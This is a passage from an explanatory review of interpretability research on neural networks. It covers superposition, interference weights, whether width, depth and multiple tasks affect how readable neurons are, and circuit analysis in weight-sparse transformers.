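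Ambiguous words can have a similar effect. Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard scores for polysemanticity to words with several meanings. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, the inputs shared a word form and did not represent two truly different concepts. The dataset consisted of ambiguous words, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary text. Sparse autoencoders had the same problem. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, between 18% and 32% of the active features in each layer failed to distinguish the meanings of a word, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did hardly any better. If the features mixed meanings only because there were too few of them, the larger autoencoder should have helped.

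Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers misread the classic examples, the neurons in image models that first made superposition seem necessary.

The theory also assumes that features correspond to directions, and that a feature's strength is its distance along its direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges this with steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. This shows that a direction can have more than one meaning, and if so, the number of directions would not tell us the number of features. But he searched for a vector that would do this, so the result doesn't show that models normally store features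 this way.

These causes matter for scaling because they have different remedies. More neurons per feature should reduce superposition and make random collisions rarer, but would not help when a neuron responds to a sum or when a researcher mistakes one word for two concepts.

### Interference weights

Superposition can obscure a circuit even when someone has correctly identified every feature in it. One part of a transformer writes a feature into the residual stream along one direction, and a later part reads from the stream along another. The strength of the connection is the overlap between the two directions. Researchers call this strength a virtual weight because the network does not store it as a separate number. When many features share the stream, some of these directions overlap even though the features are unrelated. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant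 or harmful to the model's behaviour.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) demonstrated the effect in a network like the toy model above. Turner, Wu and Batson reported finding it in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They trained the model at Anthropic on English text and computer code. It has one layer, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters.

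This model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so about 16.8 million virtual weights run directly from an input token to the score of a possible next token. Because the residual stream has 256 entries, the model has to produce all of these weights from about 2.1 million stored numbers, and it cannot set each one independently.

Turner and colleagues expected the neurons to be polysemantic, so they did not try to interpret them. Instead, they described the MLP layer as 4,096 features using a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. They then computed every virtual weight between tokens, text positions, features and next-token scores. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

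Each weight received two scores, effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is ablated. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

In one example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still gets the word right because its other parts outweigh this one. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T".

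This example is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, which don't need to be interpreted as features do, so the strange connection can't be the result of a bad label. Anyone reading the circuit from its largest weights would have thought that the model had learned to write "INutions". But large weights can also be helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights pointed to sensible continuations.

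Turner and colleagues hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse network that people could read. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85%, which left about 50 million, raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the model much worse.

Better scores would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many had effects too small to distinguish from zero. The team estimated that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates don't account for interactions between weights when many are removed together.

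The remaining weights might be easier to understand than the original parameters, and Turner and colleagues think a different set of features could make the network much sparser. Several of their transcoder's features were polysemantic. The model has only one layer, and they say their scores would be hard to compute for the largest language models. Its virtual weights show that features interfere in the residual stream, but not whether features also share neurons, because the transcoder had replaced the neurons before the analysis began.

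### Do neurons compute in superposition?

An MLP layer has to compute new features as well as store them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) addresses how many neurons a layer needs to check, for every pair of m features, whether both are active. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which is 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

The alternative is to give each neuron a random subset of the features and have it activate when at least two of them are present. Suppose one neuron's subset includes "French", "poetry", "question" and "date". It activates for a French poem, but also for a question about a date. To detect a French poem, a later part of the network averages all the neurons whose subsets include both "French" and "poetry". A French poem activates all of them. A question about a date activates only those that also include "question" and "date", so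 the average stays low.

With well-chosen subsets, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as m^(2/3), which is 100 when m is 1,000. The actual number would be larger, because the formula omits constants and slowly growing factors and describes the behavior as m becomes very large. The method also requires that few features are active at once and that each is either on or off. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves limits on how many features a given number of neurons can compute. The m^(2/3) result makes polysemantic neurons look extremely efficient, but it does not show that training produces them.

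In November 2026, Linda Linsefors argued in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity has no need to compress features.

The first of her four reasons is noise. Features in the residual stream already interfere with one another, so a neuron that reads from it receives slightly wrong values. If the neurons also shared features, they would add more errors and pass them to later layers.

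She also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The proportions of an ordinary transformer support this. Turner and colleagues' model has four neurons for every entry in its residual stream. A model with 50 layers of the same shape would have 200 neurons per entry, all writing their results into the same stream.

A network could correct some of the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. Neurons that clean up interference can't compute anything else, so the network would lose some of the benefit of sharing neurons.

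Linsefors's last reason is an empirical result from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), which studied a language model's weights directly. Its method, VPD, found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers were computing many more things than they have neurons, one would expect more active subcomponents than neurons. This is suggestive, but it depends on VPD having found everything the layers do, and on each subcomponent doing only one thing.

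The absolute-value experiment counts against her view, because training did lead those neurons to share features. But the inputs to that network contained no interference, and no later layers received its errors. The pair-checking method can handle inputs already in superposition, at least in theory. It is unclear whether it would still be worthwhile in a deep transformer, where errors can build up from layer to layer.

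Her essay addresses another problem, which is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* how to build an MLP layer that stores facts without training, and prove that it needs about as few parameters per fact as any method could. Earlier experiments found that trained language models come close to the same limit. Since each neuron has hundreds or thousands of weights, a layer this efficient can store many more facts than it has neurons.

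Facts therefore have to share neurons, but the neurons could still be readable. Twenty neurons that each detect one broad property, such as "city" or "French", can be on or off in more than a million combinations, so a combination can identify a fact even though no neuron stands for that fact alone. There is some evidence that trained models work this way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

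If Linsefors is right, neurons could remain readable in very large models, apart from random collisions and other accidents, but the connections between them could become harder to interpret because they all pass through a crowded residual stream. A researcher could then label every neuron correctly and still be misled by connections like the one from "IN" to "utions".

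## Does width, depth or the number of tasks make neurons harder to read?

Networks usually gain neurons, layers and tasks together, so comparing a small network with a large one does not show which kind of growth made the large one harder to read. Under the theory of superposition, more neurons should reduce crowding among features, more tasks should increase it, and more layers should give errors more chances to build up. The evidence on width comes mostly from image networks, and the evidence on tasks from small recurrent networks built by neuroscientists.

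### Width

When Nick Cammarata and others did some of the first research on circuits in neural networks, they studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, and could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, reported that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after some ordinary changes to the architecture, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and the training data the same, so the original neurons cannot have been hard to interpret because the network was too small.

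He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of size and found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in the larger versions were more specific. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars.

The cleanest test of width changed a single layer. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese technology press, describes how Cammarata cut InceptionV1's layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This network has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the narrow layer. He could interpret all ten neurons, although each should have responded to a mix of unrelated features if crowded networks pack such features together. One neuron responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten detectors for curves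 at different angles. Two others responded to various round shapes.

This experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, only rare features shared dimensions. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the toy model may not predict much sharing in this layer. Narrowing a layer that detects rarer things, such as particular breeds of dog, would be a better test. The features in the simplest toy networks also had nothing in common, so a neuron had no broader category to cover.

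Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. A neuron first responds to one thing, and during training it extends to things that are similar in some respect, then to things similar to those. Leiphone illustrates this with a neuron that first responds to yellow canola flowers and then extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, although every step was small. Cammarata gives a real example from a language model, where a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

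If he is right, knowing a neuron's main job gives you a good idea of where to look for its other jobs, whereas under superposition it gives you almost none. But people can find a chain of resemblances between nearly any two things, so the theory needs a stricter test than a plausible chain. One such test is to watch a neuron during training, because each new thing it detects should resemble something it already detected. Cammarata did this with the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1 with the original architecture, and reports that they were expanding to detect similar things.

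Cammarata has a simpler explanation for the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He concluded that it detects a V shape. Researchers had studied the neuron with feature visualization, in which a program adjusts a picture's pixels to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training images included so many cats and dogs that these synthetic pictures tended to pick up whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata made the program follow the way real images activate the neuron, and he also looked at what lowers its activation. Fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered its activation.

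He also corrects his interpretation of a circuit he helped publish in *Zoom In*, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons would have to recover the car feature from that combination, and he found none that did. He now thinks the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides, which helps to recognise both dogs and cars.

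These labels make more sense than "cats and cars", but they give less information about the picture. Someone who sees the V-shape neuron activate still has to follow its connections to find out whether the network has recognised a cat. A narrow network could therefore have a good label for every neuron and still be hard to understand, because the important distinctions would lie in combinations of neurons.

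Other work on InceptionV1 suggests that examining single neurons does miss some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found extra curve detectors that filled gaps between those visible in single neurons. Neurons that respond to broad, overlapping ranges of angles could produce this result without superposition, since a curve at an in-between angle would partly activate two neighbours. But the autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings, which is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's view. According to Leiphone, he found the reverse in his own comparison, where autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

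Cammarata presents his essay as an informal working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised coverage in MIT Technology Review.

In an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) sampled about 84 neurons from each of nine image networks and tested whether people could predict what activated them. Paid online workers saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that did the opposite, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers.

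The nine networks ranged from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, which is the closest the study came to testing width alone. The workers chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the differences between networks were too small to matter in practice. Neurons in the newest designs were, if anything, slightly harder to predict than InceptionV1's. Neurons that were active on few images were no easier to predict than the rest, so activation sparsity did not help either.

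The 80% also depended on an easy test. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most strongly activating test images with images from the 99th percentile of activation, and the workers' accuracy dropped sharply.

The two studies differ most clearly on ConvNeXt. Cammarata found more than 99% of the neurons in its last layer readable, while the workers found its neurons no easier to read than InceptionV1's. This may be partly because Cammarata had better tools and plenty of time, while the workers had 18 pictures and saw neurons from many layers, not just the last. His theory might also explain their trouble with the harder test, because the strongest images would show a neuron's main function and the weaker ones its offshoots. But the workers had to make predictions that could turn out wrong, and an expert who looks at a neuron and judges that it makes sense has not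 passed that test.

Neither study suggests that width alone makes neurons much harder to read. But a wider network has more neurons, and if Cammarata is right, each has a narrower function.

### Depth

Extra layers don't necessarily change what any one neuron responds to, but they make it harder to trace how the network reaches its output. If every neuron in a sparse network, including the output, has four inputs, there are 4² = 16 paths back from the output through two layers, 4⁴ = 256 through four layers and 4¹² = 16,777,216 through twelve. At ten seconds per path, a person could check the four-layer network in 43 minutes, but the twelve-layer network would take more than five years without a break.

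The number of connections grows much more slowly than the number of paths, because many paths share neurons. If each layer of the 12-layer network has 100 neurons, at most 4,404 connections lead to the output, and checking them would take about 12 hours. However, a list of connections does not show what they do together.

On any one input, many of the paths carry nothing. A neuron whose activation is zero passes nothing on, so every path through it drops out. The number of remaining paths depends on how many of each neuron's four inputs are active:

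| Active inputs per neuron | Paths after 4 layers | Paths after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 16,777,216 |
| 3 | 81 | 531,441 |
| 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight-sparse language models of Gao and colleagues have about 1 activation in 4 nonzero, as in the bottom row, but their neurons have a few dozen connections instead of four. If each neuron had 24 inputs and 6 were active, there would be about 2.2 billion active paths after 12 layers.

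Following only the strongest active paths also gets harder with depth, because each accounts for less of the output. If one of each neuron's inputs always supplies 70% of its activation, the strongest path accounts for 24% of the output after 4 layers and only 1.4% after 12.

Someone who follows only the active paths can also miss a fault. In a room with smoke but no steam, the only active path in the smoke alarm network runs through neuron A, so tracing it would not reveal the connection from neuron B that silences the alarm when a pot is boiling.

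In actual language models, a fairly small share of the neurons seems to account for most of the computation on any one input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, cites an experiment on a mixture of experts that kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, which raised the loss by 2.9%. But if each of the 320 could influence all 320 in the next layer, there would still be about 10 billion paths through four layers. A short explanation also requires most of those influences to be negligible.

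Zimmermann and colleagues found that in most of their networks, a layer's depth had little to do with how well people could predict its neurons' responses. The exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million images, whose later layers were easier to read than their early ones. InceptionV1's late layers were originally harder to read than its early ones, but Cammarata fixed this by changing the architecture without making the network shallower.

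These comparisons are between layers of the same network, so they do not show what happens when a network gets more layers. Zimmermann and colleagues included DenseNet-201, which has about four times as many layers as ResNet-50, but its layers are also connected differently. Neither their study nor Cammarata's varies depth while keeping the width, architecture and task the same.

### Number of tasks

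Neuroscientists have studied multi-task networks to understand why brains have specialised regions. The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) describes how Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues at New York University trained recurrent networks on 20 related tasks at once. The main networks had 256 neurons each. In a typical task, the network received a stimulus from some direction on a circle and had to respond in the same direction. Other tasks required it to respond in the opposite direction, wait before responding, or compare two stimuli. A separate input indicated which task to do.

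Yang's team judged a neuron's part in a task by how much its activity varied between different stimuli. If this variance is V₁ in one task and V₂ in another, the neuron's preference between the two is:

(V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

The result is 1 if the neuron's activity varies only in the first task, −1 if it varies only in the second, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

After training, the neurons of one network fell into about 15 groups. These mostly corresponded to steps that several tasks had in common. For example, one group served all the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Two tasks required the network to attend to one kind of stimulus and ignore another. Each of these tasks had its own group, and a third group served both. Switching off the first task's group ruined that task and left the other intact, while switching off the shared group damaged both, along with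 other decision tasks.

The team then used the weights to explain this behaviour. The two separate groups inhibit each other, and the input that signals the second task silences the first group. Ablations support this circuit, whereas Hasani's thesis provides no circuit with this kind of support for the 19-neuron driving controller. But the circuit's parts are groups of neurons, and neurons within a group can respond to different directions.

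Whether such groups formed depended heavily on the activation function. Yang's team trained 256 networks with various settings. More than 80% of those using ReLU, or a smooth version of it called softplus, developed more than five groups. About 80% of those using functions that level off at high values, such as tanh, had only two groups, the minimum the team's method allowed. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) repeated the comparison with 11 tasks. Both softplus and tanh networks got more than 95% of trials right on every task, but only the softplus networks had clear groups of neurons.

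In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that the tanh networks have a similar organisation, but it does not line up with individual neurons. Training tends to separate computations that would interfere with one another. When activations cannot be negative and training also penalises high activity, these computations tend to occupy different neurons. In a tanh network, they can instead occupy different patterns across the same neurons. Two networks of the same size can therefore perform the same tasks equally well even if only one has neurons that a person can read separately.

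Driscoll and colleagues also compared networks trained on 1, 2 and 15 tasks. They looked for patterns of activity that stay constant as long as the input does. A network that had to remember a direction formed a ring of such patterns, with a different position for each direction. A network trained on two memory tasks, one of which required it to respond in the opposite direction, used the same ring for both. The 15-task networks also reused these mechanisms, although a few unusual tasks, such as deciding whether two stimuli match, had mechanisms of their own.

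Unlike features in superposition, these tasks shared neurons because they required the same computation. The sharing persisted in networks nearly ten times as large, even without noise, so a shortage of neurons does not explain it. A neuron that helps to store a direction may be active in ten tasks and still perform the same function in all of them. If a researcher named the neuron after the first task in which it was active, it would appear to become polysemantic as the network learned more tasks.

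The effect of adding a task depends on how the network learns it. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 14 tasks and then froze all the connections between neurons. They then taught the networks a 15th task, remembering a direction and responding in the opposite one, by training only the input that identifies the task. The networks learned it, and networks previously trained on just two tasks that contained the necessary steps learned it about as well. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked those steps learned more slowly or failed.

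Yang's team trained some networks on one task after another while protecting the connections that mattered for earlier tasks. These networks reused neurons from earlier tasks for later ones, and many neurons came to respond to a mixture of task variables. Networks trained on all the tasks at once had more specialised neurons. Two networks that can do the same tasks may therefore differ in readability because of the order in which they learned them.

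More tasks can also make a network's representations more orderly. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that multi-task networks come to represent the variables behind their tasks in a form that carries over from one situation to another. They did so even when most of the tasks had little to do with those variables. But a population of neurons can be orderly in this way even if no single neuron is easy to label. Tasks can also end up in separate parts of a network. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an image network that developed separate subnetworks for recognising faces and recognising objects.

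Twenty related tasks are few compared with what a language model learns. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that their networks were so neatly organised because the tasks consisted of a few reusable steps. A language model must also learn many rare facts, and two unrelated facts may have no step in common. Adding millions of facts could therefore affect neurons differently from adding another memory task.

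## Do sparse weights make a language model readable?

The driving controller has few neurons, few connections and one narrow task. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also used few connections, but they trained larger networks on a broader task. Most of their transformers have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, and they learn to predict Python code, which takes many different skills.

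Leo Gao explains the choice of weight sparsity in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. When most weights are zero, few parts of the model can affect each other directly, and overlapping features create no interference weights. He adds that this comes at a "terrible cost" in training. Other kinds of sparsity may help too. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina made a small model's neurons easier to label by limiting only its activations.

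### Training with most weights at zero

As in ordinary training, each step first adjusts every weight slightly in a way that should reduce the loss. The training program then keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a table held 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05 and the limit were two, the program would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can return at the next step, but only if a single adjustment makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept.

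A model starts with all its connections, and the share it may keep falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end up with about 1 weight in 1,000. As this share falls, the program also makes larger adjustments at each step. Without this change, the gradual schedule brought no benefit. In most runs, each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights so that it does not become permanently inactive.

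The model keeps one dense part, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, about 4.2 million in all. The table adjusts the scores for the next token based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which. It is easy to interpret, but it leaves the sparse weights with an easier task than an ordinary language model has.

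The training text was fairly easy as well. Larger language models generated all 35 billion tokens, and 10 billion of these were deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped this would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but they did not test how much it mattered.

### Finding the circuit for one task

The team wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it must decide from a file's name whether to open the file for reading or writing, or remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

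For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. It treats the model as a graph. The nodes are neurons, attention channels (the individual numbers an attention head works with), and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. A circuit with one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

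Each node has a switch that either leaves it on or freezes it at its average, and the setting is the same for every input. The program looks for the setting of the switches that minimises

task loss + *k* × number of nodes switched on

where *k* controls how strongly it favours small circuits. Training normally works by small adjustments, which a switch does not allow. The program therefore gives each switch a hidden number, turns the node on when that number is positive, and adjusts the number as if the switch moved smoothly. Finally, it picks the circuit size that just reaches the target loss of 0.15.

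The team measures readability mainly by the number of edges in these circuits. They average this number over the tasks with a geometric mean, so a few large circuits raise the result only moderately. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges average 100, whereas their arithmetic mean is 505.

On this measure, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The ratio was similar at every target loss the team tried. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, because freezing them severely damaged the model's performance.

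Counting edges favours sparse models almost by definition. If a circuit connects ten nodes to ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, and a model with one in ten weights nonzero has about 10. A person still has to understand 20 nodes in either model.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in an image-recognition transformer. He deleted 70% or 90% of the weights after training, then trained the model further to recover its accuracy. The circuits for recognising single kinds of object then had about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively. But they used slightly more of the model's nodes, an increase of 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points from 15.0% in the dense model.

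The share of nonzero weights in Zhang's models was still at least 100 times that in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and Zhang's models had not been trained under a sparsity limit from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes in language models that had. He trained three sparse models and one dense one, each with two layers, on short English stories. The sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, compared with 1.4 million in the dense one.

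In Drori's two tasks that required choosing a pronoun to match someone's name, all three sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes than the dense model's. In the third task, which required choosing a question mark or a full stop to end a sentence, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of sparse models therefore also appears when counting nodes instead of edges, although it varies with the task.

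### Following circuits by hand

A small circuit can still be incomprehensible, so Gao and colleagues also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit that closes strings is the cleanest. It uses an attention head, which gives the current token a query and each earlier token a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current token.

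In this model's vocabulary, a round bracket followed by an opening quotation mark is a single token. One neuron in the first MLP layer, the "quote detector", is positive on these tokens for both single and double marks. Another, the "quote type classifier", is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

An attention head several layers later uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is nearly the same for every token, so when the string is about to end, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one. These 12 nodes and 9 edges do the task almost perfectly when everything else is frozen.

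This explanation runs from the input to the output, unlike the descriptions of the driving controller's neurons, but it covers only one behaviour.

The bracket-counting circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Three residual channels mark each opening square bracket. An attention head in an early layer attends equally to every token, so it computes the average number of opening brackets per token. If this average exceeds a threshold, a later head raises the score of two closing brackets.

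The flaw is that the average depends on the length of the text. Here is how the method would work with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted | Brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |

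Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability. These predictions are stronger evidence than the ablations because the team used the explanation to find mistakes that the original task did not reveal.

The diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the team left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons to draw it, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition. They also checked that one of the layers they removed was mostly amplifying the signal of the layer before it. Replacing the removed layer's contribution with a multiple of that signal raised the loss on ordinary Python by 0.0007, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004.

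The explanation of the third circuit is only partial. A program sets a variable called "current" to either a set or a string, and the model later has to continue the code in a way that fits that type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the program defines its type. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and copies the type.

Gao and colleagues would eventually like to read a model by following its connections, without first choosing a task. To judge how realistic this is, they counted all the edges between each circuit's main parts and the rest of the model:

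| Circuit | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the model | Prospects without a chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

Only one of the three looks promising, and the team chose all three because they seemed simple. The circuits for the remaining tasks may well be harder to interpret.

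A node's label also has to describe more than whether the node is active. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The sign of a node's activation can also matter. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe automatic labels for the neurons and residual channels of one of OpenAI's sparse models. In their example, the strongest positive activations occur on the Python keyword "for" and the strongest negative ones on the function "sorted", so the labelling program describes each sign separately. They caution that nobody has fully validated these labels.

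### More zeros or more width

Gao and colleagues studied how readability changes with size by comparing each model's loss on ordinary Python with the average size of its circuits. Setting more weights to zero at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

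Widening the model helps because the same number of connections can go in more places. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten connections in 100 positions, and about 15 billion times as many ways to place them in 1,000. The wider model can therefore represent more functions, while each neuron has fewer connections on average.

This need not contradict the toy model of superposition, in which a wider network often just learned more features and remained equally crowded. The toy network gained connections as it grew, while the number stayed fixed here. Ordinary language models also gain connections when they get wider, so we can infer little about them from this improvement. Gao and colleagues suggest that widening the sparse models from thousands of channels to millions might separate the concepts that still share nodes in the harder circuits.

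All the models had the same number of layers, so the comparison does not test whether circuits become harder to trace as the number of possible paths multiplies with depth. It also used the same 20 tasks for every model. A wider model may close strings with a smaller circuit, but it has also learned to predict code that the narrower model could not, and the tasks do not measure how readable the circuits for those new abilities are.

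Training on more text made the models better at predicting Python, but they usually needed larger circuits for the same tasks. More width had the opposite effect on circuit size. Developers normally increase size and training together, so even within this method it is unclear how scaling up would affect readability overall.

### Does the model use the circuit that pruning finds?

A circuit can do a task in isolation even if the full model does it differently. Drori tested for this by giving his pruning program a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size carries some information, but finding a small circuit does not prove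 that the model learned the task.

Some nodes also changed their role when he removed the rest of the model. In the complete model, one node was positive on male names, but in the pruned circuit it was negative on female ones. An attention head that normally focused on the name attended equally to every word after pruning. It still copied the right information, because the remaining values were large only for names.

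The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The complete model did not use this shortcut, since it still gave the right answer 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences.

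One cause is that transformers rescale the residual stream before a layer reads from it. Removing most of the nodes weakens the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, and a few nodes with weak effects can seem to do the whole task. When Drori held the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits became much larger. This only partly solved the problem, because in one model the larger circuits generalised even worse.

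He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. He chose zero because it produced smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, though, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. He concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training makes models more readable.

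These problems affect the 16-fold difference in size more than they affect the three circuits that Gao and colleagues read by hand. The team used the bracket circuit to predict new errors and found them in the complete model. A circuit that existed only after pruning would probably have failed that test. The overall comparison has no such check for each task, so the true difference could be smaller if pruning finds shortcuts more easily in sparse models.

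*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., August 2026) reports an independent attempt at sparse training. The team trained a model on English web text, with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small and 26.8 million nonzero weights in its layers. They then looked for circuits for four tasks. The circuits for two of these tasks, comparing numbers and choosing pronouns, worked about as well as those from the team's own method, which breaks an already trained dense model into sparse parts.

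The other two tasks were completing a function's documentation and working out which of two people receives something. Removing the circuits for these tasks hardly affected the model's performance, or even improved it, so the circuits were not necessary. This is a poor result for sparse training at that size, but the model had no limit on activations and kept about 32% of its weights, roughly 320 times the share in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Mild sparsity may therefore not be enough, but the much sparser models remain untested at that size on English.

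### Explaining single weights

Each of these circuits describes what parts of a model do in one task, but those parts may do something else in other text. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim therefore asked whether a person could explain what a single weight does across all text, in work first presented as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026). They wanted a short rule for each weight that predicts when removing it would change the model's output.

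They first remove one weight and record where in a large body of text this changes the model's predictions most. A language model then writes short Python functions, each a rule that might describe those places. For example, a rule might be true whenever the current word is "import" or "from".

To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule is true. If the loss is L₀ for the intact model, L₁ without the weight, and L₂ with the weight restored only where the rule is true, the rule's recovery is

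r = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

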